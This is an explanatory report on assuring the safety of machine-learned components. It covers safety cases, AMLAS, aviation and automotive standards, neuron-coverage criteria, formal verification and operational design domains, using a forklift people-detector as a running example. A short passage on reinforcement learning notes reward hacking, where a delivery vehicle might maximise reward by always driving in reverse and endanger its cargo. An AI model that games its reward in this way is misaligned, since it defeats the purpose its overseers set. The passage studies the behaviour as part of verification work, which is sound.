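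When a component has no full specification, engineers usually make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something like a set of test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. In conventional cases the reasoning is mostly deductive, with a top claim that follows from smaller claims about components. For a learned component, much of the reasoning is statistical. If a network did well on a set of test images, for example, engineers infer that it will probably do well on similar images, and they then have to justify what they count as similar.

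### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, divides this work into six stages. Each stage has a template argument, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

Scoping defines what the network is responsible for. The hazard analysis of the whole truck produces the requirement to stop before reaching a person. Given the earlier braking distances, version B's part is to detect anyone in the truck's path before they are within 3.15 metres. The claim is that a network that does this will keep the truck safe in this warehouse, and the evidence is a description of the aisles, the truck and the network's place in it. The requirement isn't yet specific to images or neural networks, so a laser scanner could also meet it. AMLAS assumes that the hazard analysis is correct, so a mistake there carries through every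 later stage.

The engineers then translate the requirement into terms that fit a model. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and can first see a picker at 6.75 metres. It takes 12 images before the picker is 3.15 metres away. The engineers might require the network to mark the person in at least 90% of those images, and to meet the same threshold in dim light and for people who are crouching or half hidden by a carton. They claim that a network that performs this well would satisfy the scoping requirement, and they support the claim by analysing what the truck does after a miss and after a false alarm.

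Data management serves much of the purpose for version B that a detailed specification serves for version A. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) summarises four properties under which developers write requirements for the data. For version B, relevance could mean that the images come from the camera model fitted to the trucks, and accuracy that two people have checked every box drawn around a picker. Completeness could mean that there are images from every aisle, shift and posture, and balance that a reasonable share of them come from the night shift. The claim is that such data are enough for the network to learn the required behaviour. The evidence is a written justification of the data requirements and a check of the images against them. If the engineers list crouching among the postures, they have set a requirement about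 crouching for the data rather than for the code.

In model learning, the developers train several candidate networks, test each on images they have set aside, and choose one. They also log their design choices, and use the log and the test results to support the claim that the chosen network meets its requirements.

A separate team then verifies the network on images that the developers have never seen. This team looks for failures as well as measuring average performance, so it might collect 500 images of people kneeling at the bottom shelf. It claims that the network meets the requirements on independent data, including the hard cases.

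For deployment, engineers install the network in a truck and run whole scenarios, such as a dummy sliding out from between two racks. The claim at this stage is that the truck, with this network installed, meets the scoping requirement to stop in time. They also log the network's errors in operation, because vibration may blur images that were sharp in the laboratory.

If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. AMLAS can't show that the list of postures, lamps and jackets is complete. People who know the warehouse still have to judge that, but a reviewer can read their reasons and notice omissions, such as raincoats.

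### From a hazard rate to a target for the model

The figure of 90% needs a justification too. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a figure of this kind for an example system that watches for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the pilots if they are about to pass one.

Aviation practice normally sets numerical failure targets for hardware only, and since a frozen network is deterministic, it may seem odd to assign it a failure probability at all. Pai gets one from the inputs:

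$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network $f$ gets input $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in use. These probabilities make up the operational profile. Two warehouses with the same network can have different failure rates because their operational profiles can differ.

The pilots are already looking out for signs, so the safety assessment rates a faulty alert as minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how failures of the parts can make the whole system fail, divides this allowance among the parts. The allowance for missed signs is $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight. An aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so the target per sign is $2\times10^{-4}$, or one miss in 5,000.

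The system takes 12 images as it approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same independent chance $p$ of a miss, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals $2\times10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which lowers the failure rate to about $5\times10^{-5}$. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

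Pai also estimates how many test images the developers need. The measured error rate should have at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of differing from the true rate by more than 0.012, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, then gives 26,393 independent images. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does require the images to come from the conditions of actual use.

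Most of the improvement from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000 comes from assuming that misses are independent. On the same assumption, a miss rate of about 5.5% per image would reduce failures to one in a million. But 12 images of one sign taken within a few seconds are nearly identical. The forklift also gets 12 images. Suppose version B misses one picker in 1,000 in all 12 images because that picker is kneeling, and marks everyone else in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.1%, a hundred times better than Pai's requirement, but the truck still fails to stop for one picker in 1,000, five times the allowed rate.

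Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula is only for setting requirements. Testers must check the finished component on realistic sequences, including against the overall target of one miss in 5,000. This answers the objection, but it means an assessor shouldn't accept the per-image figure as evidence that the truck will stop. Developers can still use it to decide when a network is worth testing further. Pai also notes that the figures are somewhat optimistic because the analysis leaves out false alarms. A forklift brake would need a stricter target in any case, because a picker with their back turned can't act as a second line of defence, as a pilot can.

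### Components that learn by trial and error

Version B learned from labelled images, which an assessor can inspect. In reinforcement learning, a component tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. It has no fixed data set, because its actions determine which situations it meets.

AMLAS-RL, the adaptation by Imrie and colleagues, keeps the six stages, but its data management stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of data sets. The verifiers withhold the verification plan from the developers. The four data properties apply mainly to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the real environment. Safety requirements also stay closer to those for the whole system, because an assessor can judge whether a single turn of the wheels is safe only as part of a route, whereas the result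 for a single image can be marked right or wrong on its own.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its cargo. It earns reward for getting closer to the destination and loses 0.1 for each time step in a zone and 10 for a collision. The developers tested it in 1,000 random trials. The verifiers ran another 500 random trials, then 250 in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. They also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour from 5,000 further trials and used it to calculate the probabilities.

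| Test | Reached destination (required: at least 60%) | Average time steps in zones (limit: 20) | Collisions (limit: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three target figures from random starts but missed two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the plans. The independent team found a weakness that the developers' tests had hidden by averaging the results.

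Reward hacking is another concern. The vehicle could earn a high reward by always driving in reverse, which might endanger the cargo. Imrie and colleagues therefore want verification to cover more than the reward function, and they want the error log to record whole sequences of actions.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's concept papers apply the same idea to aircraft in more detail. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and tests up the right. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, adds a second V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W. The added work, called learning assurance, is meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

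Developers still maintain traceability, but for a learned component they record where each piece of data came from, who labelled it, and which data and training run produced each version of the model. If an updated model stops marking people on ladders, an engineer can't find a faulty line of code but can find the batch of images that changed. EASA also wants separate data sets for training, tuning and the final test. It expects strict independence between them for critical components but may accept some overlap for less critical ones.

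Developing a learned component involves some decisions that don't follow from any higher requirement. EASA calls these derived requirements, and developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Suppose version B's developers set it to ignore anything smaller than 40 pixels because tiny detections cause false alarms. They may regard this as tuning, but a picker whose legs are hidden by a pallet might measure 35 pixels at 6 metres, and version B would then ignore that person.

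EASA asks for numerical bounds on generalisation, meaning the model's performance on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied data. Applicants must also show that the model behaves the same after they convert it to run on the aircraft's small computer rather than the large ones used for training.

ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is supposed to turn this approach into a standard that both European and American regulators can accept. It had not appeared by early December 2026. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December. The standard's supporting information, example applications and analysis of reinforcement learning are planned for June 2027.

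The first issue of the standard will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled data, up to assurance level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA worried about getting the standard in time for its own rules. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that those rules are moving ahead anyway.

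The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic concern, that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the intended conditions. The FAA has tried this on a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function is at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, so the case shows that such an agreement is possible but is weak evidence that one could be reached for a brake.

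The FAA's concern seems justified for learned components. With hand-written software, a strict process gives some confidence because reviewers can check each step against the one before. But a team could follow every step of the W and still produce a network that misses kneeling people, and only tests of that network would reveal the flaw.

### Cars: malfunction, insufficiency and AI

Car makers divide the problem among three documents. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a corroded connector that freezes the camera image or a programming error that discards every tenth image. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. For example, low sun may hide a pedestrian from the network even when the camera, computer and program are all working correctly. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering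 condition. Developers have to search for such conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

A component malfunctions if it departs from its specification, and is insufficient if it meets the specification but still causes harm. If version B misses a crouching picker, the failure could be either, depending on whether its specification required it to detect crouching people. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers both kinds of failure for AI elements in vehicles and includes guidance on safety requirements, data sets and the assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full international standard.

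UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics that the case must address, and developers who think a topic doesn't apply have to explain why. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor reviews the case. Developers must also attach measurements to their claims and keep measuring while the vehicle is in service. If the case for version B includes a claim that trucks meet a crouching picker once a week, and the logs record five a day, the claim is false and the developers have to revise the case.

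Binding international rules are moving in the same direction. Under UN Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, approval authorities audit the manufacturer's safety processes as well as testing the car. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, run a safety management system that authorities can audit, and report on how their vehicles perform in service. These duties would apply whether or not any of the driving system is learned, which fits Nolte and colleagues' view that much of the difficulty comes from the open road.

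### How much confidence an argument deserves

Two safety cases can have the same structure but deserve very different amounts of trust. In a 2023 paper on uncertainty in the assurance of machine learning, Burton and Herd look for doubt in the assumptions about context, the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim. For version B, the warehouse may have changed since the engineers described it, the labels on the test images may be wrong, or the component may do well on those images but still fail in the aisle. More test images help only if the doubt comes from having too little evidence.

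Burton and Herd later worked with Zacchi to quantify such doubts. Pai describes their use of subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, adding up to 1. In its usual form, with $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against, the uncertainty is $2/(r+s+2)$. If version B marks the person in 9 images out of 10, the uncertainty is 0.17. At 9,000 out of 10,000, the success rate is the same but the uncertainty falls to 0.0002. The second figure is misleading if all 10,000 images come from the day shift. An assessor can give the evidence less weight for that reason, but how much less is a judgement. Pai adds that this work doesn't explain how to derive a model's targets from the safety objectives for the system.

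Assurance 2.0, introduced by Bloomfield and Rushby in 2020, puts more weight on reasoning than on a single number. Each step of the argument should be deductive where possible, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Whoever writes the case should state any doubt that remains. They must also record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and answer or accept each one. They should weigh evidence by how well it separates the claim from its opposite. Suppose the claim is that version B detects crouching people, and the evidence is that it marked 97% of all people in a test. If only 1% of them were crouching, a network that missed every crouching person could still score 97%, so the result barely supports the claim. A test on 500 crouching people would separate the two possibilities.

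Critics of safety cases think a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look strong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. A well-known example is the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

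The delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. Its requirement limits every mission to 20 time steps in the damaging zones, but the evidence is an average of about 16, so many missions could have exceeded the limit. The developers' 60.2% success rate is only 0.2 points above the 60% requirement, and the sampling error in 1,000 trials is about three points either way. Two codes are swapped in the formal properties for the mathematical model, so as printed they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and to reach its destination in at most 10%. The reported results suggest that the team ran the calculation correctly, and the example was only meant to illustrate a method. But the vehicle went through five documented stages of work, and none of these points appears in the published account.

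Defenders reply that a written argument makes such mistakes possible to find. A reader can compare the limit of 20 with the average of 16 because both appear in the same case, whereas a report of good test results alone would have given no reason to check. Assurance 2.0 goes further by making the search for objections part of building the case. This is a good reply, but it depends on someone independent having the time, skill and authority to object, and the Nimrod's safety case also had reviewers. There is little experimental evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

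The criticism is stronger for learned components, because so much depends on whether the data are representative, and a developer can assert that in one sentence. The obvious defeater for version B is that there may be a group of pickers it never detects in any image. The developers can't rule this out by improving the written argument, so they have to look for such people.

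## When has a learned component been tested enough?

The team could search forever for pickers whom version B never detects, because it can always photograph one more person. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem, and they settle it with a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding when tests have exercised enough of a system or its inputs. The best-known criteria count the parts of the program's code that the tests run.

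### What code coverage proves

Suppose version A's program contains one decision: stop if the truck is moving and either something is near or the scanner reports a fault. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. The strictest criterion in aviation, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), only requires testers to show that each condition can change the decision independently of the others, and four tests are enough.

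| Test | Near | Fault | Moving | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in "near", tests 2 and 3 only in "fault", and tests 3 and 4 only in "moving", and the decision changes each time. If the programmer had forgotten the scanner fault, test 3 would fail, but tests 1 and 2 would still pass, even though together they run every line and produce both outcomes.

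Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least $n+1$ tests for a decision with $n$ conditions, while testing every combination needs $2^n$. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reports that the software of five airborne units contained two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests per second, trying all combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. Even MC/DC has a reputation for being expensive, and aviation guidance requires it only for level A software. Level C software needs tests that run every statement.

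Engineers first write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a requirement may be missing, the tests may be incomplete, or the program may do something nobody asked for. Full MC/DC on version A is therefore good evidence that the program has no hidden extra behaviour, but not that 3.5 metres is the right distance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues observed that a single test can reach full structural coverage of version B. This is true even for MC/DC, because the program's main decision, whether a neuron's sum is above zero, has only one condition, and one photograph produces both positive and negative sums. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured a weaker criterion, the share of lines executed, on 15 networks for tasks such as steering a car and detecting malicious files. Ten random inputs executed every line for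 every network. Code coverage doesn't measure what a network has learned, because all of that is in its parameters, which count as data.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$:

$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \text{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

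*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, presents a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative.

- First layer: $a_1=4x+y$, $a_2=-2y$, $a_3=-x+y$
- Second layer: $b_1=2a_1-7a_2+a_3$, $b_2=3a_1+6a_2-5a_3$, $b_3=-a_1+4a_2+9a_3$

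| Input $(x, y)$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Coverage so far, $t=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 11 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 45 | 0 | 4/6 = 67% |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 5/6 = 83% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6/6 = 100% |

Three inputs reach full coverage, though the last two alone would be enough. With a threshold of 10, the same three inputs cover only $a_1$ and $b_2$, or 33%. Real networks are just as sensitive to the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured the coverage of sets of 100 images on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at 0.75. The theory gives a safety assessor no basis for choosing a threshold.

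DeepXplore also generates tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree, then gradually changes the input to make one network disagree with the others and to switch on an inactive neuron. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. This was a real error, but comparing networks may have contributed more to finding it than trying to switch on inactive neurons. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding the neuron goal raised coverage by only one or two percentage points. It made the generated images more varied, but the search found fewer disagreements.

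*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) made the measure finer. It records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If $a_1$ ranged from 0 to 20 in training and $k$ is 4, the outputs 11, 0 and 1 in the table reach two of the four sections. An output of 25 would fall outside the training range, in what the paper calls the corner-case region. A separate criterion counts how many of these regions the tests reach, and another counts the neurons that were among the most active in their layer on at least one test.

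Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding into it as its conditions. In the strictest version, two test inputs cover a pair of neurons if changing from one input to the other switches the first neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in its layer, and switches the second neuron too. The inputs (3, −1) and (0, −1) cover $a_1$ and $b_1$ because $a_1$ goes from 11 to 0, $a_2$ stays on, $a_3$ stays off, and $b_1$ goes from 8 to 0. They also cover $a_1$ and $b_3$, so they cover two of the nine pairs between the layers. Three other variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value, because a network's output can change a great deal without any neuron switching. Covering every on-off pattern of the whole network would be more thorough, but six neurons have up to 64 patterns and 300 have up to $2^{300}$.

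*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, 2018) introduced surprise adequacy, which measures how much each test differs from the training data. The tester runs an image through the network and records the outputs of chosen neurons as a list of numbers, called a trace. One form of the measure estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one, and a low density means high surprise. The other form is a ratio of two distances. Suppose version B labels an image "person", the nearest training trace with that label is 6 units away, and the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label is 4. The surprise is $6/4=1.5$. To measure surprise coverage, the tester divides a chosen range of these values into buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one test.

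Kim wanted test inputs that are surprising but still relevant to the task. Retraining on inputs chosen this way improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. Unlike neuron counts, the measure can pick out the photographs that version B's network processes least like its training images, so that a person can look at them.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The early evidence for these criteria came mostly from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues found that adding them to a test set raised coverage, and took this as a sign that higher coverage means a better chance of finding defects. Li and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). Adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images occupy very little of it.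 Earlier methods had probably found faults because they were searching for adversarial examples, which also raised coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of the early tests. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They then altered sets of 100 images with one of the two attacks, producing 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classified digits or small photographs or steered a car. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (about 0.75), and 33 were negative. Images in sets with higher coverage also tended to be less natural.

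The study's design partly explains the negative results. The added term interferes with the attack because both affect how the image is changed, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its strongest setting. The same setting could therefore give a test set high coverage and few successful attacks. The study is better evidence that raising coverage is a poor goal for generating tests than that coverage does harm in general, and Harel-Canada and colleagues stop short of calling coverage useless.

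Yan, Tao and colleagues studied the effects of retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they generated tests that raised coverage and retrained networks on them, but the networks' quality did not rise to match. The coverage-guided search was also less effective than an ordinary attack that ignores coverage.

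Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) raise a reasonable objection to all these comparisons in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They point out that a test set made up only of attacks should find many faults and still have low coverage. The same is true of ordinary software, where one test that triggers a bug covers less than a broad suite that triggers none. They prefer to compare nested test sets, each containing the one before, and plant artificial faults in networks to see which sets catch them. On this view, the 2019 and 2020 studies show that coverage doesn't measure fault-finding but leave open whether it measures thoroughness.

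Their own review casts doubt on that hope for NLC, a 2023 criterion with some of the best reported results. NLC measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and vary together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the extra tests lower coverage. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim had earlier proposed a rival criterion, surprise coverage, but readers can check the arithmetic.

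The most recent large study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested older and newer coverage criteria on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the criteria respond to novelty and hardly at all to error. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial samples produced only about 3% to 5% more of them. The criteria were better at measuring variety. Coverage rose with the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the diversity of categories in 30.

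The case for using neuron-based coverage as a safety argument is still poor after nine years of work. High coverage is not a good reason for an assessor to trust version B's brake, though low coverage may indicate that a test set is narrow.

### Coverage of the inputs

A tester can instead list the conditions in the warehouse and count how many of them the tests cover. Suppose four factors matter, with three settings each: light (bright, dim, flickering), clothing (pale, dark, high-visibility), posture (standing, crouching, kneeling) and view (clear, half hidden by a carton, seen through a rack). These settings can be combined in 81 ways. Combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software, often requires only that every pair of settings from different factors appear in at least one test. There are 54 such pairs, and nine well-chosen photographs can cover them all.

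Testing pairs works well in ordinary software because most known failures depend on only one or two factors. Nobody has shown that this holds for pedestrian detectors. Version B might miss only people who are kneeling, in dark clothes, in dim light, and nine photographs cover just 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. With four factors the team can test all 81 combinations, but ten such factors would give 59,049. One photograph per combination would also be too few, since the network may detect one kneeling person and miss the next. The team would need statistics to decide how many successes to require for each combination.

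Scenario coverage also accounts for movement. Developers of automated cars describe a type of situation, list its parameters, and count how many ranges of values they have tried in simulation or on a track. For the forklift, one such situation is a picker stepping out from between two racks. Dividing the forklift's speed, the picker's speed and the distance between them into ten ranges each gives 1,000 cases. Each further parameter divided this way multiplies that number by ten, so developers usually concentrate on the cases that are common or close to a collision.

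Engineers can use the same grid to check what the network had a chance to learn. If version B's 200,000 training images all contain people, the 81 combinations have about 2,470 images each on average, but the combination of dark clothes, dim light, kneeling and a half-hidden view might have only 12. The smallest count is much more informative than the total. Engineers who find a missing combination also know whom to photograph, which they couldn't learn from a missing neuron.

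As in AMLAS, nothing shows that the list of factors is complete, so the tests could cover all 81 combinations without ever including a raincoat. Input distribution coverage tries to rely less on human foresight. It trains a second network to find the main ways in which images vary, then counts the combinations of those features that the tests include. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. But the second network also learns from data, so it is unlikely to find a feature for raincoats if the warehouse images come from a dry summer.

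### What a proof can guarantee

Tests check only the inputs they try, but formal verification can sometimes prove a property for every input in a region. In the toy network, $b_1$ is on at (3, −1), with a value of 8. Suppose noise can move each input by up to 0.1. Then $a_1$ lies between 10.5 and 11.5, $a_2$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and $a_3$ stays at zero. So $b_1$ is at least $2\times10.5-7\times2.2=5.6$, and it stays on for all of the infinitely many inputs in that square. If the noise can reach 0.4, the lower bound falls to −1.6 and the proof fails. In this case the property is also false, because the input (2.6, −1.4) switches $b_1$ off.

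In larger networks these ranges often widen with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything, because the simple calculation ignores that neurons depend on the same inputs. Better verifiers track these dependencies, or split the problem into cases according to which neurons are on, though $k$ undecided neurons can produce $2^k$ cases.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues applied formal verification to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. For most of the networks, they proved that, within a defined region of inputs, the network would never report the situation as clear when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof is close to what an assessor of a brake would want, because it concerns safety and covers a whole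 range of situations. For another property, the verifier found a counterexample.

It was possible because "straight ahead and approaching" can be written as limits on five numbers. Nobody can write limits on pixel values that describe all images of a person, so for image networks researchers usually prove local robustness, meaning that the answer for one particular image stays the same under any sufficiently small change. They can do this for much larger networks. The annual competition for verification tools has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though it allowed only very small changes to the images.

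Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change of total size below 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about a third of one brightness step per value. Such a guarantee would help version B with camera noise, but it would not cover the same picker kneeling down, which changes thousands of pixels by far more.

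Proofs about language models are at a much earlier stage. In 2024 Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. A frontier model has many billions of parameters, and nobody has a formal statement to prove for most of the behaviour its users care about.

### A coverage figure for an agent

Version D receives orders as text, reads replies from its tools, and acts on both. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, a 20-piece order has $10^{100}$ possible forms, most of them nonsense, and the tool replies add many more. Neuron coverage offers little help, since even the language-model study by Ren and colleagues covers only models performing single language tasks, not agents that use tools.

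The tools are easier to count. If the agent has 12, a team can check that its tests include each tool and each of the 144 ordered pairs, but there are 248,832 possible sequences of five calls. The team would probably learn more from combining the tools with things that can go wrong, such as an offline scanner, an out-of-date map, a worker's message that contradicts the order, or a tool that returns an error. Twelve tools and eight such problems make 96 combinations, and it would be useful for the warehouse owner to know that the team had tested all of them.

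The team could infer much less from the figure about the next order. Since the agent's plans vary with the wording and between runs, a single pass in each combination is weak evidence. The team should at least vary the wording between runs and report the number of runs and failures for each combination. People would also write the list of problems, and they may not foresee every plan the agent could find.

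Ordinary coverage can still be useful here if the agent's commands to the trucks first go through a small hand-written program that rejects any speed above a limit and any route into an occupied aisle. Such a program has ordinary decisions and written requirements, so engineers can test it to full MC/DC. Passing those tests would show that the program applies its rules correctly to whatever the agent sends, although someone still has to choose rules that make the aisle safe.

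## Does limiting where a system operates make it predictable enough?

The engineers of version B can't test every condition the network might encounter, but they can restrict the trucks to well-lit aisles with dry floors. The team then has fewer conditions to test and can expect fewer surprises. Makers of automated cars and of aircraft systems that use machine learning rely heavily on limits of this kind.

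### A domain for the forklift

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls these limits the operational design domain (ODD). Its 2018 edition, as quoted in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on place, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A level 4 car drives itself only within its ODD, while a level 5 car would have no such limits.

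The definition does not specify how to write a domain down. In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, which gave developers a common set of headings, and ISO 34503 followed in 2023 with much the same structure. Both sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers roads, junctions, fixed structures and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself. A short domain for the forklift might look like this.

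| Group | Condition | What the domain permits | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | Aisle, junction or loading dock | 3 |
| Scenery | Floor | Dry or damp | 2 |
| Environment | Light | Bright, dim (at least 50 lux) or flickering | 3 |
| Environment | Air | Clear or dusty | 2 |
| Moving objects | People's clothing | Pale, dark or high-visibility | 3 |
| Moving objects | People's posture | Standing, crouching or kneeling | 3 |
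| Moving objects | View of the person | Clear, half hidden or through a rack | 3 |
| Moving objects | Other trucks nearby | None, or at least one | 2 |
| Moving objects | The truck's speed | Up to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 to 3 metres per second | 3 |
| Moving objects | The truck's load | Empty or loaded | 2 |

These ten lines permit $3^6\times2^4=11{,}664$ combinations. A team that spent five minutes on each would need about 120 eight-hour shifts to test them all. The maker can truthfully state this domain after testing a few hundred combinations, because a domain describes the conditions the designers intended, whether or not anyone has tested them.

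Narrowing the domain still helps a great deal. If the owner rules out the loading dock, damp floors, dusty air and flickering lamps, the count falls to 1,296. The owner can enforce all four limits with a locked gate, a mop, an extractor fan and new lamps. The owner could also rule out kneeling, but pickers would still kneel to reach stock on the bottom shelf. A limit on how people behave is an assumption, and the truck will eventually meet someone who breaks it.

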